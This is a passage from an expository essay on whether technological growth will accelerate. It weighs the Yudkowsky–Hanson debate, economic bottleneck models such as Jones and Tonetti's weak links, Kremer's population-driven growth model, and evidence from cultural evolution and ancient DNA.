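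The four-year total assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each takes twice as much thought as the last, every doubling takes two calendar years and growth never accelerates. If each takes 50 percent more, the total is eight years. The calculation also assumes that new computers reach every researcher immediately, that running them costs nothing extra, and that the doublings don't run into a physical limit.

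Its most demanding assumption is that only thinking takes time. Suppose that six months of the original two years went on factory work that no amount of thinking could shorten:

| Doubling | Years, thinking only | Total | Years, with factory work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.88 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.69 | 4.81 |
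| 10 | 0.004 | 3.996 | 0.50 | 8.00 |

With the factory work, progress would become four times as fast, but it would stop accelerating at one doubling every six months.

Yudkowsky concedes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be twice as frustrated about waiting for telescopes. But he adds that many laboratories close overnight so that their staff can sleep, which suggests that people rather than instruments limit their work. This shows that faster researchers would help at first, but not that the instruments could keep up with researchers a thousand times as fast.

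Yudkowsky no longer relies on the series. By 1998 he was calling it an illustration of feedback rather than a technical argument, and by 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter far more than faster chips. His *Sustained Strong Recursion* suggests that giving much better computers to engineers at the chip maker Intel might shorten an 18-month doubling time only to 17 months, because computing power was not what held them back. On his view, better tools for human researchers would not produce the acceleration that replacing the researchers would.

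### Hanson's reply

*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes a debate about whether faster processors mean faster progress. Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains had not become any faster, and that computers had become enormously faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the overall rate of progress. The computer scientist Hal Finney answered that there might still be too little computing power in the world to make a difference. That is possible, but Hanson's first point still shows that progress can accelerate without better minds.

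Hanson also thinks innovation is too widely spread for one mind to dominate it, and he debated this at length with Yudkowsky in 2008. Yudkowsky summarized Hanson's position, without Hanson's confirmation, as the view that AI would improve mainly through the work of the whole world economy, with any single system contributing only a tiny part. Yudkowsky answers that large groups of people combine their thinking badly. His example is a 1999 online chess game in which Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people playing together. Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov was apparently reading his opponents' discussions during the game, which weakens the example.

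In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson reviews a story in which a small team builds an AI that redesigns itself within hours and then takes over the world. He objects that technology has mostly improved gradually and that leading teams have usually been only modestly ahead of their rivals. The story also depends on a simple design that makes a machine better at everything, and he sees little reason to expect one. Human students mostly learn particular skills and are bad at applying them elsewhere. The closest precedent he finds is when humans first learned to talk, reason and copy one another, and it was roughly a million years before they took over.

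These objections are stronger against a sudden takeover by one system than against faster progress overall. Hanson himself expects a large acceleration. He has modelled an economy in which software copies of human brains do the work, and he estimates that its output might double in anywhere from a week to a year, compared with about 15 years now. The copies would not need to be smarter than people, because companies could make as many as they had computers to run.

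He bases the shorter estimates on earlier jumps in growth, which he links to animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky objects that other people choose different precedents and get different answers. The list gives some support to both men. Animal brains and humans were new kinds of mind, but farming and industry came from people whose brains had hardly changed, and those later jumps led to the fastest growth so far.

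## The view that slower-changing inputs set the pace

Other writers accept that software is improving quickly, and some think AI may come to match people at every kind of task. But they doubt that technology as a whole would speed up nearly as much, because new technology also requires factories, energy, experiments and human labour. The informal version of their argument starts from the fact that computers have helped design computers for decades. Economists have turned the same idea into models that give growth rates and dates.

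### Computers already help to design computers

The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that self-improving superintelligences already exist and that Intel is one of them. Vinding quotes him at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel's engineers design each generation of chips on computers. Faster chips let them run more detailed simulations and hand more of the work to design software, so Intel's products help it make better ones. But this loop never produced runaway growth. Naam points out that Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got bigger, and so did the growth of Google's revenue, staff and servers.

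A company's growth is a poor measure of how fast its technology improves. Revenue growth can slow because the company has already reached most of its potential customers, even while its products improve faster than before. Kurzweil's figures, in which the doubling time of computing shrank during the twentieth century, are compatible with everything Naam says about Intel.

The example does show that a feedback loop doesn't guarantee runaway growth. Yudkowsky would agree, since he thinks faster computers barely speed up Intel's engineers. But he attributes this to the engineers' unchanging brains, so he expects the loop to speed up once AI replaces the engineers. Naam thinks that people working together, with software and shared knowledge, are already a superhuman intelligence, so replacing the people would be a smaller change than it sounds.

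Vinding takes this further, arguing that human ingenuity is one tool in a very large collection and that the newest tools have always helped to make the next ones. If a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. Getting more of those involves much of the rest of the economy, so whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the whole economy can. He accepts that the world's growth rate has jumped before, but he thinks recent trends in economic growth, and particularly in hardware, give some reason to doubt another jump.

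This does not settle how much software could improve before it ran short of some input. A shortage that appears after a thousandfold improvement matters much less than one that appears after a twofold improvement. Chip factories and power stations are also a small part of the economy, so they could expand quickly for some years without the rest of the economy doing the same.

Tyler's essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* starts from the same facts but seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Tyler agrees that nobody could design a modern processor without computers. He infers that the explosion Good predicted is already under way, because people and machines together form an intelligent system that improves itself. When he began programming, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32K of memory and spent much of his time managing memory, a task that software now does automatically.

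Much of the disagreement is about the word "explosion". Tyler applies it to any process of self-improving intelligence, however slow, and traces the current one back to the first animal brains. Naam and Vinding use it to mean an abrupt rise in the growth rate. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year forever could count as exploding in Tyler's sense, so his conclusion does not support claim 4, that the rate keeps rising.

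Tyler also predicts that nothing sudden will happen when people drop out of the loop, because by then machines will be writing most of the code and people will be reviewing it less and less often. But the change will be gradual only if people give up reviewing gradually. Suppose a new version of a program takes 90 days of coding and 10 days of human review, and machines then do the coding a thousand times faster. A new version now takes about 10 days, nearly all of it review. Dropping the reviews altogether would make the process more than a hundred times faster again.

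### Why fast progress can lose its weight

Economists call the main mechanism behind this view Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. When workers in one sector become more productive, their wages tend to rise, and other sectors have to pay more to keep their staff. A nursing home that needs as many carers as before therefore gets more expensive, while the faster-improving sector's products get cheaper. If people buy only slightly more of those products, that sector's share of spending falls, and its progress adds less and less to overall growth.

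The table below shows two sectors that each start with half of all spending. Productivity grows at constant rates of 10 percent a year in one and 1 percent a year in the other.

| Year | Fast sector's share, elasticity 0.5 | Overall growth | Fast sector's share, elasticity 2 | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 30% | 3.7% | 85% | 8.6% |
| 50 | 11% | 2.0% | 99% | 9.9% |
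| 100 | 1% | 1.1% | 100% | 10.0% |

Overall growth falls towards the slow sector's rate if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, and rises towards the fast sector's rate if it is above 1.

Computers seem to fit the first pattern. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although a chip now has some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. An elasticity below 1 predicts this fall. The earlier rise shows that the share can also grow for a while, for example when firms find new work for computers.

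Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's mechanism to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, production consists of many tasks, which automation moves from people to machines. The tasks left to people become bottlenecks, so growth can stay moderate even as the share of tasks automated approaches 100 percent. They also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

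### How high the ceiling is

The size of the effect is easiest to see with hardware held fixed while software improves. Here "software" has Growiec's broad meaning of all instructions, from people and programs together. The standard formula is:

output = [w × hardware^p + (1 − w) × software^p]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution is σ, and w is the weight of hardware. If the two inputs have equal weights, hardware stays at 1 and the elasticity is 0.5, then p is −1 and the formula becomes:

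output = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/software)

However large software gets, the second term can only shrink to zero, which is why output never more than doubles.

Growiec and colleagues fitted their model to American data with an elasticity of about 0.83 between hardware and software and a weight of 0.44 on hardware. The results are very different:

| Elasticity | Weight of hardware | Software × 10 | Software × 100 | Ceiling |
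|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.83 | 0.44 | 3.2 | 7.8 | about 61 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | none |

Hardware and software are complements at both elasticities, since 0.5 and 0.83 are below 1. But the higher elasticity raises the ceiling from 2 to 32, and the small change in weight then nearly doubles it. We can therefore infer very little about how much improving software could achieve from the fact that the inputs are complements.

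Even with the high ceiling, growth does not accelerate. If software improved tenfold every decade under the fitted values, people would become much richer, but output growth would slow from about 12 percent a year in the first decade to 9 percent in the second and 7 percent in the third.

No single value is correct, because published elasticities refer to different pairs of inputs. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature survey that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and individual studies with values between 0.4 and 0.7. Growiec's 0.83 is the elasticity between hardware and software. The elasticity can also depend on how many production methods are available. If there is only one way to make something, hardware and software must be used in fixed proportions, but a firm with several methods to choose from can use more machinery to make up for poor instructions, or the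 reverse.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They take the idea partly from the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of production, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Every task in their model is essential, so even if all but one could produce an infinite amount, total output would be no greater than the output of the remaining task.

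In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has not risen in proportion.

The model combines substitution and complementarity. Within a task, a machine can fully replace a person:

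output of a task = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × people)

The elasticity between tasks is only 0.3. Firms hand a task over to machines as soon as machines can do it more cheaply than people. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machine productivity in American private business has grown faster than human productivity by an average of at least 3.6 percentage points a year since 1950. At that rate, a machine's productivity relative to a person's would roughly double in the twenty years after a switch.

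They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken on new tasks. Private business would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity. Better machines on the old tasks would have added little, because the tasks people still did would have limited overall growth.

This result depends on a shaky measurement of how quickly machines took over tasks. The data came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far firms had automated each one over the decades. It put the automated share in private business at 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If tasks moved to machines at only half the estimated pace, the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the explanation. The exercise also assumes the low elasticity, so the 87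 percent is not independent evidence for weak links.

### What perfect software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti use a simple formula for the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. Infinitely good software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs were 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it were 0.3. If AI did all cognitive labour, estimated at a third of GDP, the gain would be about 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75.

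Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another calculation by Jones that also gives 19 percent, but with cognitive labour making up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.2 and 35 percent at 0.3.

All these figures are too pessimistic because they hold the output of the other tasks fixed, as if the people whose thinking AI replaces would then do no other work. If cognitive workers were half the workforce and all moved to the remaining human tasks, where they were as productive as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19. The formula also uses the 2 percent that people now spend on software as a measure of what software can do, but an AI system that ran laboratories or drove lorries would do work that today's accounts record under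 labour.

### The simulated growth paths

The full model adds a feedback loop. Firms spend part of their output on research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines faster than they improve people. Machines then take over more tasks, including tasks in research, and output rises again. Jones and Tonetti run this forward in two versions:

- In the version that continues past patterns, machines improve as they have across private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate.
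- In the version that breaks with the past, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

So the leading weak-links model predicts acceleration even without a break from past trends, which supports claim 3. It differs from Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's views mainly in how long the acceleration takes.

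They treat the two versions as extremes, and neither is a forecast. The fast one starts at about twice the actual American growth rate, so its dates should not be taken literally. The results also change between drafts. In slides for a May 2026 talk, about a month after the paper, Jones put growth in the fast version at 13 percent in 2040.

Where the acceleration comes from is easier to see in the authors' growth equation. When machines' share of income is steady, output per person grows by roughly:

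human improvement + other changes + automation rate / (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With the values for private business, this is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.7/0.7, or about 2.3 percent. Automation at a constant rate therefore gives constant growth, however many tasks machines already do. Growth accelerates only if the automation rate or one of the other terms goes up.

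In their simulations, Jones and Tonetti let the −0.6, an unexplained drag on past productivity, fade slowly to zero. Removing it would add 0.6 percentage points to growth, which is more than the entire rise to 2.5 percent by 2075. Some of the acceleration in the slow version therefore comes from this assumption rather than from AI.

The long-run result turns on the strength of the feedback, which the authors call Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If it is above 1, growth explodes. They calculate 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, the eventual growth rate in the slow version is:

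(0.95 × 1%) / (1 − 0.95) = 19%

Growth in the slow version thus ends up close to the 20 to 30 percent that Growiec expects, but it takes far longer to get there. A Φ of 0.90 would give only 9 percent. Φ also rises with the elasticity. By the paper's approximate formula, raising the elasticity alone from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts Φ for private business from about 1 to 1.3, which turns steady growth into explosive growth.

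Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do every task. Growth explodes if they can, but if 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth in the slow version eventually falls to 0.5 percent, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth statistics which one the economy was on.

### When automation removes the bottleneck

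One reply is that bottlenecks are themselves tasks, which AI can also automate. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that ideas in the Jones–Tonetti model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, inventors would have strong reasons to focus on whatever held production back. When human work on a task becomes scarce, wages for that work rise, and so does the reward for inventing a machine that can do it.

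Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that improves AI faster than it improves anything else. The model also doesn't include digital workers as a separate input that firms could multiply quickly. But machines in the model can already fully replace people in any task they are able to do, so extra digital workers would relieve a bottleneck only if they could do the scarce task. Extra digital programmers, for example, would not help if the scarce task were rewiring houses. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to model.

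Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This follows from the model, because when machines do every task, output depends on the number and quality of machines, and firms can use output to build more of them. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

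The evidence for the date is weaker. The author relies on the research organisation METR's measurements of the growing length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and assumes that the trend will carry over to physical work. But a robot needs durable, working hands, and the author agrees that hardware engineering is now the main constraint on robotics. Jones and Tonetti's data are little help in settling this, because they end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry.

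The gain from automating only some tasks depends on what happens to the people who did them. The table below assumes an elasticity of 0.3 and starts with people doing all the tasks, with equal numbers on each. Machines then become infinitely productive at some of the tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if the displaced people stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
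| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |
| 99.9% | 19 | 19,300 |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Moving people to the work that remains makes an enormous difference long before automation is complete. But the calculation assumes that anyone can do any job, and that each job's output rises in proportion to the number of people doing it. In practice, an accountant who loses their job cannot quickly become a surgeon, and assigning a hundred surgeons to one patient would not make the treatment a hundred times faster. In both columns, each further step of the same size requires automating nine tenths of the remaining human work. Growth is fast but steady if each step takes equally long, and it accelerates if each step takes less time than the last.

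A task that looks impossible to automate may turn out to be avoidable, because engineers can sometimes find a different method instead of building a machine that copies what a person does. Jones and Tonetti describe how farmers tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Each method replaced the one before without anyone automating the old movements.

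Some tasks will be slow to automate because customers want a person to do them. Jones and Tonetti give running a kindergarten and playing professional sport as examples of work that people will probably do for decades. Bayesian Investor replies that industry can expand without such tasks. Both can be right because they are using different measures. If robots made nearly everything else almost free, people might spend most of their money on teachers, carers and athletes. Measured productivity would then grow slowly even while factories, chips and rockets improved very quickly.

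Automating all human work would still leave inputs that nobody can expand at will. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits after 2030. Growiec and colleagues leave this problem out by assuming that energy, raw materials and data are too cheap and plentiful to hold production back. If one of them is essential and its supply is fixed, it limits output even in an economy with no human workers, and the limit depends on how well producers can substitute something else for it. Automation therefore removes the bottleneck entirely only if machines take over every essential human task or make it unnecessary, at a lower cost than people, and the economy can keep producing more of the inputs that remain scarce.

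## Whether knowledge or biology drove past technological change

Claim 1, that accumulated knowledge rather than change in human biology drove past technological change, is easier to test than claims about the future. It can be checked against groups that lost much of their knowledge while their brains stayed the same, and against populations that had no contact with each other for thousands of years. The evidence also suggests that population size matters, a factor that the contrast between knowledge and biology leaves out.

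### A bow that nobody could reinvent

The psychologist Steven Pinker and others argue that humans spread across the globe because they can reason about cause and effect and so invent tools wherever they go. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) disagree. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but think nobody is smart enough to work out alone what even a small foraging group knows.

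One of their examples is the bow that the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic used to hunt caribou. The easiest way to make a powerful bow is to make it long, from a springy wood such as yew, but these Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler. A short bow bends more sharply, so making it thicker to add power makes it likely to break. The Inuit made the limbs thin from front to back and wide near the middle, and curved them to store more energy. Because wood, horn and antler are weaker under tension than under compression, they also lashed a web of sinew along the back of the bow, the side that stretches when the archer draws it. Other peoples glued the sinew on, but the Inuit probably had no glue that worked in the cold and damp.

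The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland lost the knowledge of how to make bows, kayaks and fish spears after an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who had it. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about 40 years, the group remembered these tools but could not make them. Without them, they could not hunt caribou, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and the population grew again. The Polar Inuit had the same brains as their grandparents and a strong reason to reinvent the tools, but they had not managed to do so. One small group over 40 years cannot prove that nobody could ever have reinvented the kayak.

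In 1846, ice trapped the British explorer John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Arctic. Boyd recounts in *Culture* that all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, in a place where Inuit had raised their children for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island starting in 1903. He learned from the local Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

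Knowledge of this kind can improve without anyone designing the result. In 1824 the Greenland hunter Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak without it veering off course, so he fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. It worked badly. Younger hunters copied him, but they were embarrassed by their own poor workmanship and hid the plates under the waterline, where they turned out to keep the kayak steady. Fifty years of small improvements followed. Individual intelligence played a part, since Reimer was trying to solve a problem, but the solution depended on other people's imperfect copies.

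People can also benefit from a technique they do not understand. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. A cook who skipped some of the work might not notice the danger, because harmful amounts of cyanide can be too small to taste.

Copying alone does not add to what a group knows. In Boyd and colleagues' models, people who only copy avoid the effort of learning things themselves, but the more of them there are, the more outdated their shared knowledge becomes when conditions change. The group gains if people copy selectively, for example from the most successful hunters, or improve what they copy before passing it on.

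### The collective brain

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare a society to a brain in which people are the neurons. They attribute new ideas to lucky accidents, combinations of existing ideas and small improvements. They argue that the rate of innovation depends heavily on contact between people, the accuracy of copying and the amount of variation.

Contact matters because people can combine only the ideas they come across. Marriage outside the clan, for example, links several clans into a larger network. Variation gives people alternatives to choose from, and societies differ in how much they tolerate people who do things differently. Accurate copying keeps each generation from losing part of what the last one knew. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes how teaching has become more deliberate, from children watching adults in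 many hunter-gatherer societies to compulsory schooling after the Industrial Revolution.

Passing on techniques more accurately can add more to the number people know than inventing more of them. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and passes on 95 percent of those it already knows. The total levels off at 200, where losses equal inventions. Inventing twenty techniques per generation instead of ten would raise that level to 400, while still inventing ten but passing on 99 percent would raise it to 1,000. Writing or schools can improve copying without any change in the brain.

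The collective-brain idea is hard to test as a whole, because nearly any change in a society affects contact, copying or variation. Researchers have mostly tested one part of it, the effect of having more people to learn from.

### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) presents a model in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use each invention because an idea, unlike a field, can serve any number of farmers at once.

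Kremer starts with the output of a farming society:

output = A × p^α × T^(1 − α)

A is the level of technology, p is the population and T is the amount of land, which is fixed. The exponent α is below 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Suppose it is 2/3. The rest follows in three steps:

1. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people at the same income. With α at 2/3, population rises with the cube of technology, so technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people.
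2. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however large the population. Technology therefore grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person.
3. Population grows three times as fast as technology, which gives:

growth rate of population = 3 × g × p

A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. This is acceleration in the strict sense, even though people never become more inventive, since g is constant. If it continued, the population would become infinite at a finite date. Kremer notes that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated a similar curve in 1960 and got Friday 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke.

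Kremer tested the formula on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. He found that each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. The last column below applies that figure to the population at each date.

| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth (% a year) | Growth implied by population (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
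| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The formula fits population growth well in 1000, 1500 and 1900, but around 5000 BC population grew about 13 times as fast as it implies. Kremer suggests that the settlement of new land, and perhaps biological evolution, added to early growth. The spread of farming could also have caused a sudden rise. He attributes the slowdown in population growth since the 1960s to higher incomes, which lead people to have fewer children.

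Kremer's equation accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, largely because it fits the high rates of recent centuries. The figure falls to 62 percent when he gives longer periods more weight. The early population estimates are also rough. Kremer got similar results from three other sets of estimates, but some well-known later series are not independent of his data. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that Angus Maddison's figures for the years before 1500 rely heavily on the same population atlas as Kremer's, and that Bradford De Long's figures use Kremer's population series.

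Knowledge alone could in principle have produced the same acceleration, if each discovery made the next ones much easier. Kremer calculates that the exponent φ, which measures how much existing knowledge helps research, would have to be about 4. Each doubling of technology would then make its growth rate eight times as high, which did not happen in the twentieth century. When he combines the long-run data with modern growth rates, he gets a φ of 0.4. At that value, a population of constant size would keep inventing, but each doubling of technology would reduce its growth rate by about a third.

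On Kremer's figures, people needed accumulated knowledge to reach each new level of technology, but progress sped up because the population grew. This supports claim 1 but is little evidence that a growing store of knowledge accelerates progress by itself.

### Regions that rising seas cut off

Technology and population rose together over the long run, and each can cause the other, so better population estimates would not show which drove which. Kremer therefore compares regions that lost contact around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors.

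| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², around 1500 | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

By 1500, the larger a region's land area, the more advanced its technology. The Old World was the most advanced, and the Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians, according to Kremer, lacked even mainland tools such as boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. A random ranking of the four regions still inhabited would match their order by land area one time in 24.

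The model's densities are much less convincing. Kremer chose the value of g that gives the correct density for the Old World. With that value, the model's densities for Australia and Tasmania are roughly right, but its density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure. That value also makes people about six times as inventive as his world population data imply.

Five regions are a small sample, and they differ in climate, crops and animals as well as size. Researchers also dispute whether Tasmanian technology declined. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeological record which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept making more complex things, including clothes and canoes. Even so, brain evolution does not obviously explain the order, since modern humans had settled these regions before the seas rose.

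### Group size and tools

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied ten small-scale island societies in Oceania and found that those with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar result for 40 societies. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tools they had and 39 percent of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. The risk of food shortages, another possible explanation, was not a significant factor.

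But a comparison of 34 hunter-gatherer societies found no such relationship, which matters because everyone lived by hunting and gathering for most of human history. The size of one group may be the wrong measure for these societies, though. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) describes hunter-gatherers as moving often between camps and living with unrelated people, so they can learn from many people outside their own camp.

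These comparisons also do not show whether large populations produce better tools or better tools support larger populations. Kremer's model includes both effects. Experiments can separate them, because the researcher decides how large each group is.

Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues tested 366 male students. Nature summarised this and another study from 2013 as showing that larger groups were better at maintaining and improving cultural knowledge. In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed Derex's data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Even if Derex's reading is right, *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that the experiment tested whether groups could maintain a complex technology, not whether their technology became more complex over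 time.

Other experiments on group size also conflict. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, gave jigsaw puzzles to 80 people and found evidence that cultural accumulation increases with group size. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite for paper planes. Planes flew further over successive generations when participants could learn from one other person's plane, but not when they could learn from two or four people's planes, even though they had access to better designs. Too many examples may have overloaded their memory. Learning from one person was also no better than practising alone.

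In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that the results of mathematical models linking tools to population size depend on how the models define complexity. When they used the economist Herbert Simon's definition, which emphasises how the parts of a system interact, population size mattered much less. They add that the available evidence cannot show which definition is right, so these models give only weak grounds for attributing a particular gain or loss of technology to population size.

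The experiments compare small groups over a short time, so they provide little evidence about a world whose population grew from millions to billions over thousands of years. Kremer's explanation remains plausible at that scale, but the experiments do not confirm it.

### What biology contributed

The strongest argument for biology is that this knowledge could not have accumulated without a brain capable of learning it. Human brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that brains and culture grew together. Better hunting methods and cooking supplied the energy for larger brains, and larger brains could hold more techniques. Biology and knowledge depended on each other in this early period, so it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible for technological change.

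A small biological change may also have had a large effect. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, species that already learned from one another developed large brains under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than about 85 percent accurate, while species that mostly learned alone needed nearly perfect accuracy. The exact thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, but the result suggests that slightly better copying could have started the accumulation of knowledge. This could explain the large gap between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky takes as evidence that better minds bring high returns.

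Differences in technology between human species are also weaker evidence of differences in their minds than they seem. Neandertals had simpler technology than the modern humans who replaced them in Europe, but *On the antiquity of language* puts the Neandertal population at about a tenth of the modern human one and suggests that its small size best explains the difference.

For the period since farming began, the case for biology rests on ancient DNA, especially the rise in the genetic score for intelligence-test performance that Akbari and colleagues reported in April 2026. Migration can also change how common a variant is, so they repeated their analysis of a related score, for years of schooling, using variants' effects measured in East Asians, whose population history is different, and then in studies of families. Both analyses supported a rise, although the family evidence was weaker.

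What selection favoured remains unclear. The score for household income rose by 1.12 standard deviations, more than the score for intelligence, although most of the selection happened in societies with no record of household income. Many of the same variants are associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so they may have spread because of their effects on metabolism. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in variants associated with brain volume, and they could not tell whether the rise in the schooling score came from its cognitive or non-cognitive part.

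*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* examined 3,244 ancient West Eurasians and also found that a score for general cognition rose. But a score for variants linked to language stayed the same over nearly 19,000 years. That fits the view that the language abilities people use to pass on knowledge were in place before farming.

Similar evidence from the rest of the world is thinner. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) tested for selection in Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas. It found 31 signals in 7,244 people, compared with Akbari's 479 places in the genome. Selection is harder to detect in a smaller sample, so the lower number does not mean that selection was weaker elsewhere. But a trend measured in West Eurasia cannot explain why people in the Americas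 developed farming and cities independently.

Even taken at face value, the West Eurasian trend predicts only a small change in ability. *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* reports that the variants in one such score explain about 5.2 percent of the variation in intelligence among people today, which is a correlation of about 0.23. If Akbari's score were equally predictive, its rise of 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years would correspond to about 2.5 IQ points. The real genetic change could be larger, because the score misses many relevant variants, or it could be zero, if selection favoured something else.

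### How a constant brain can still limit progress

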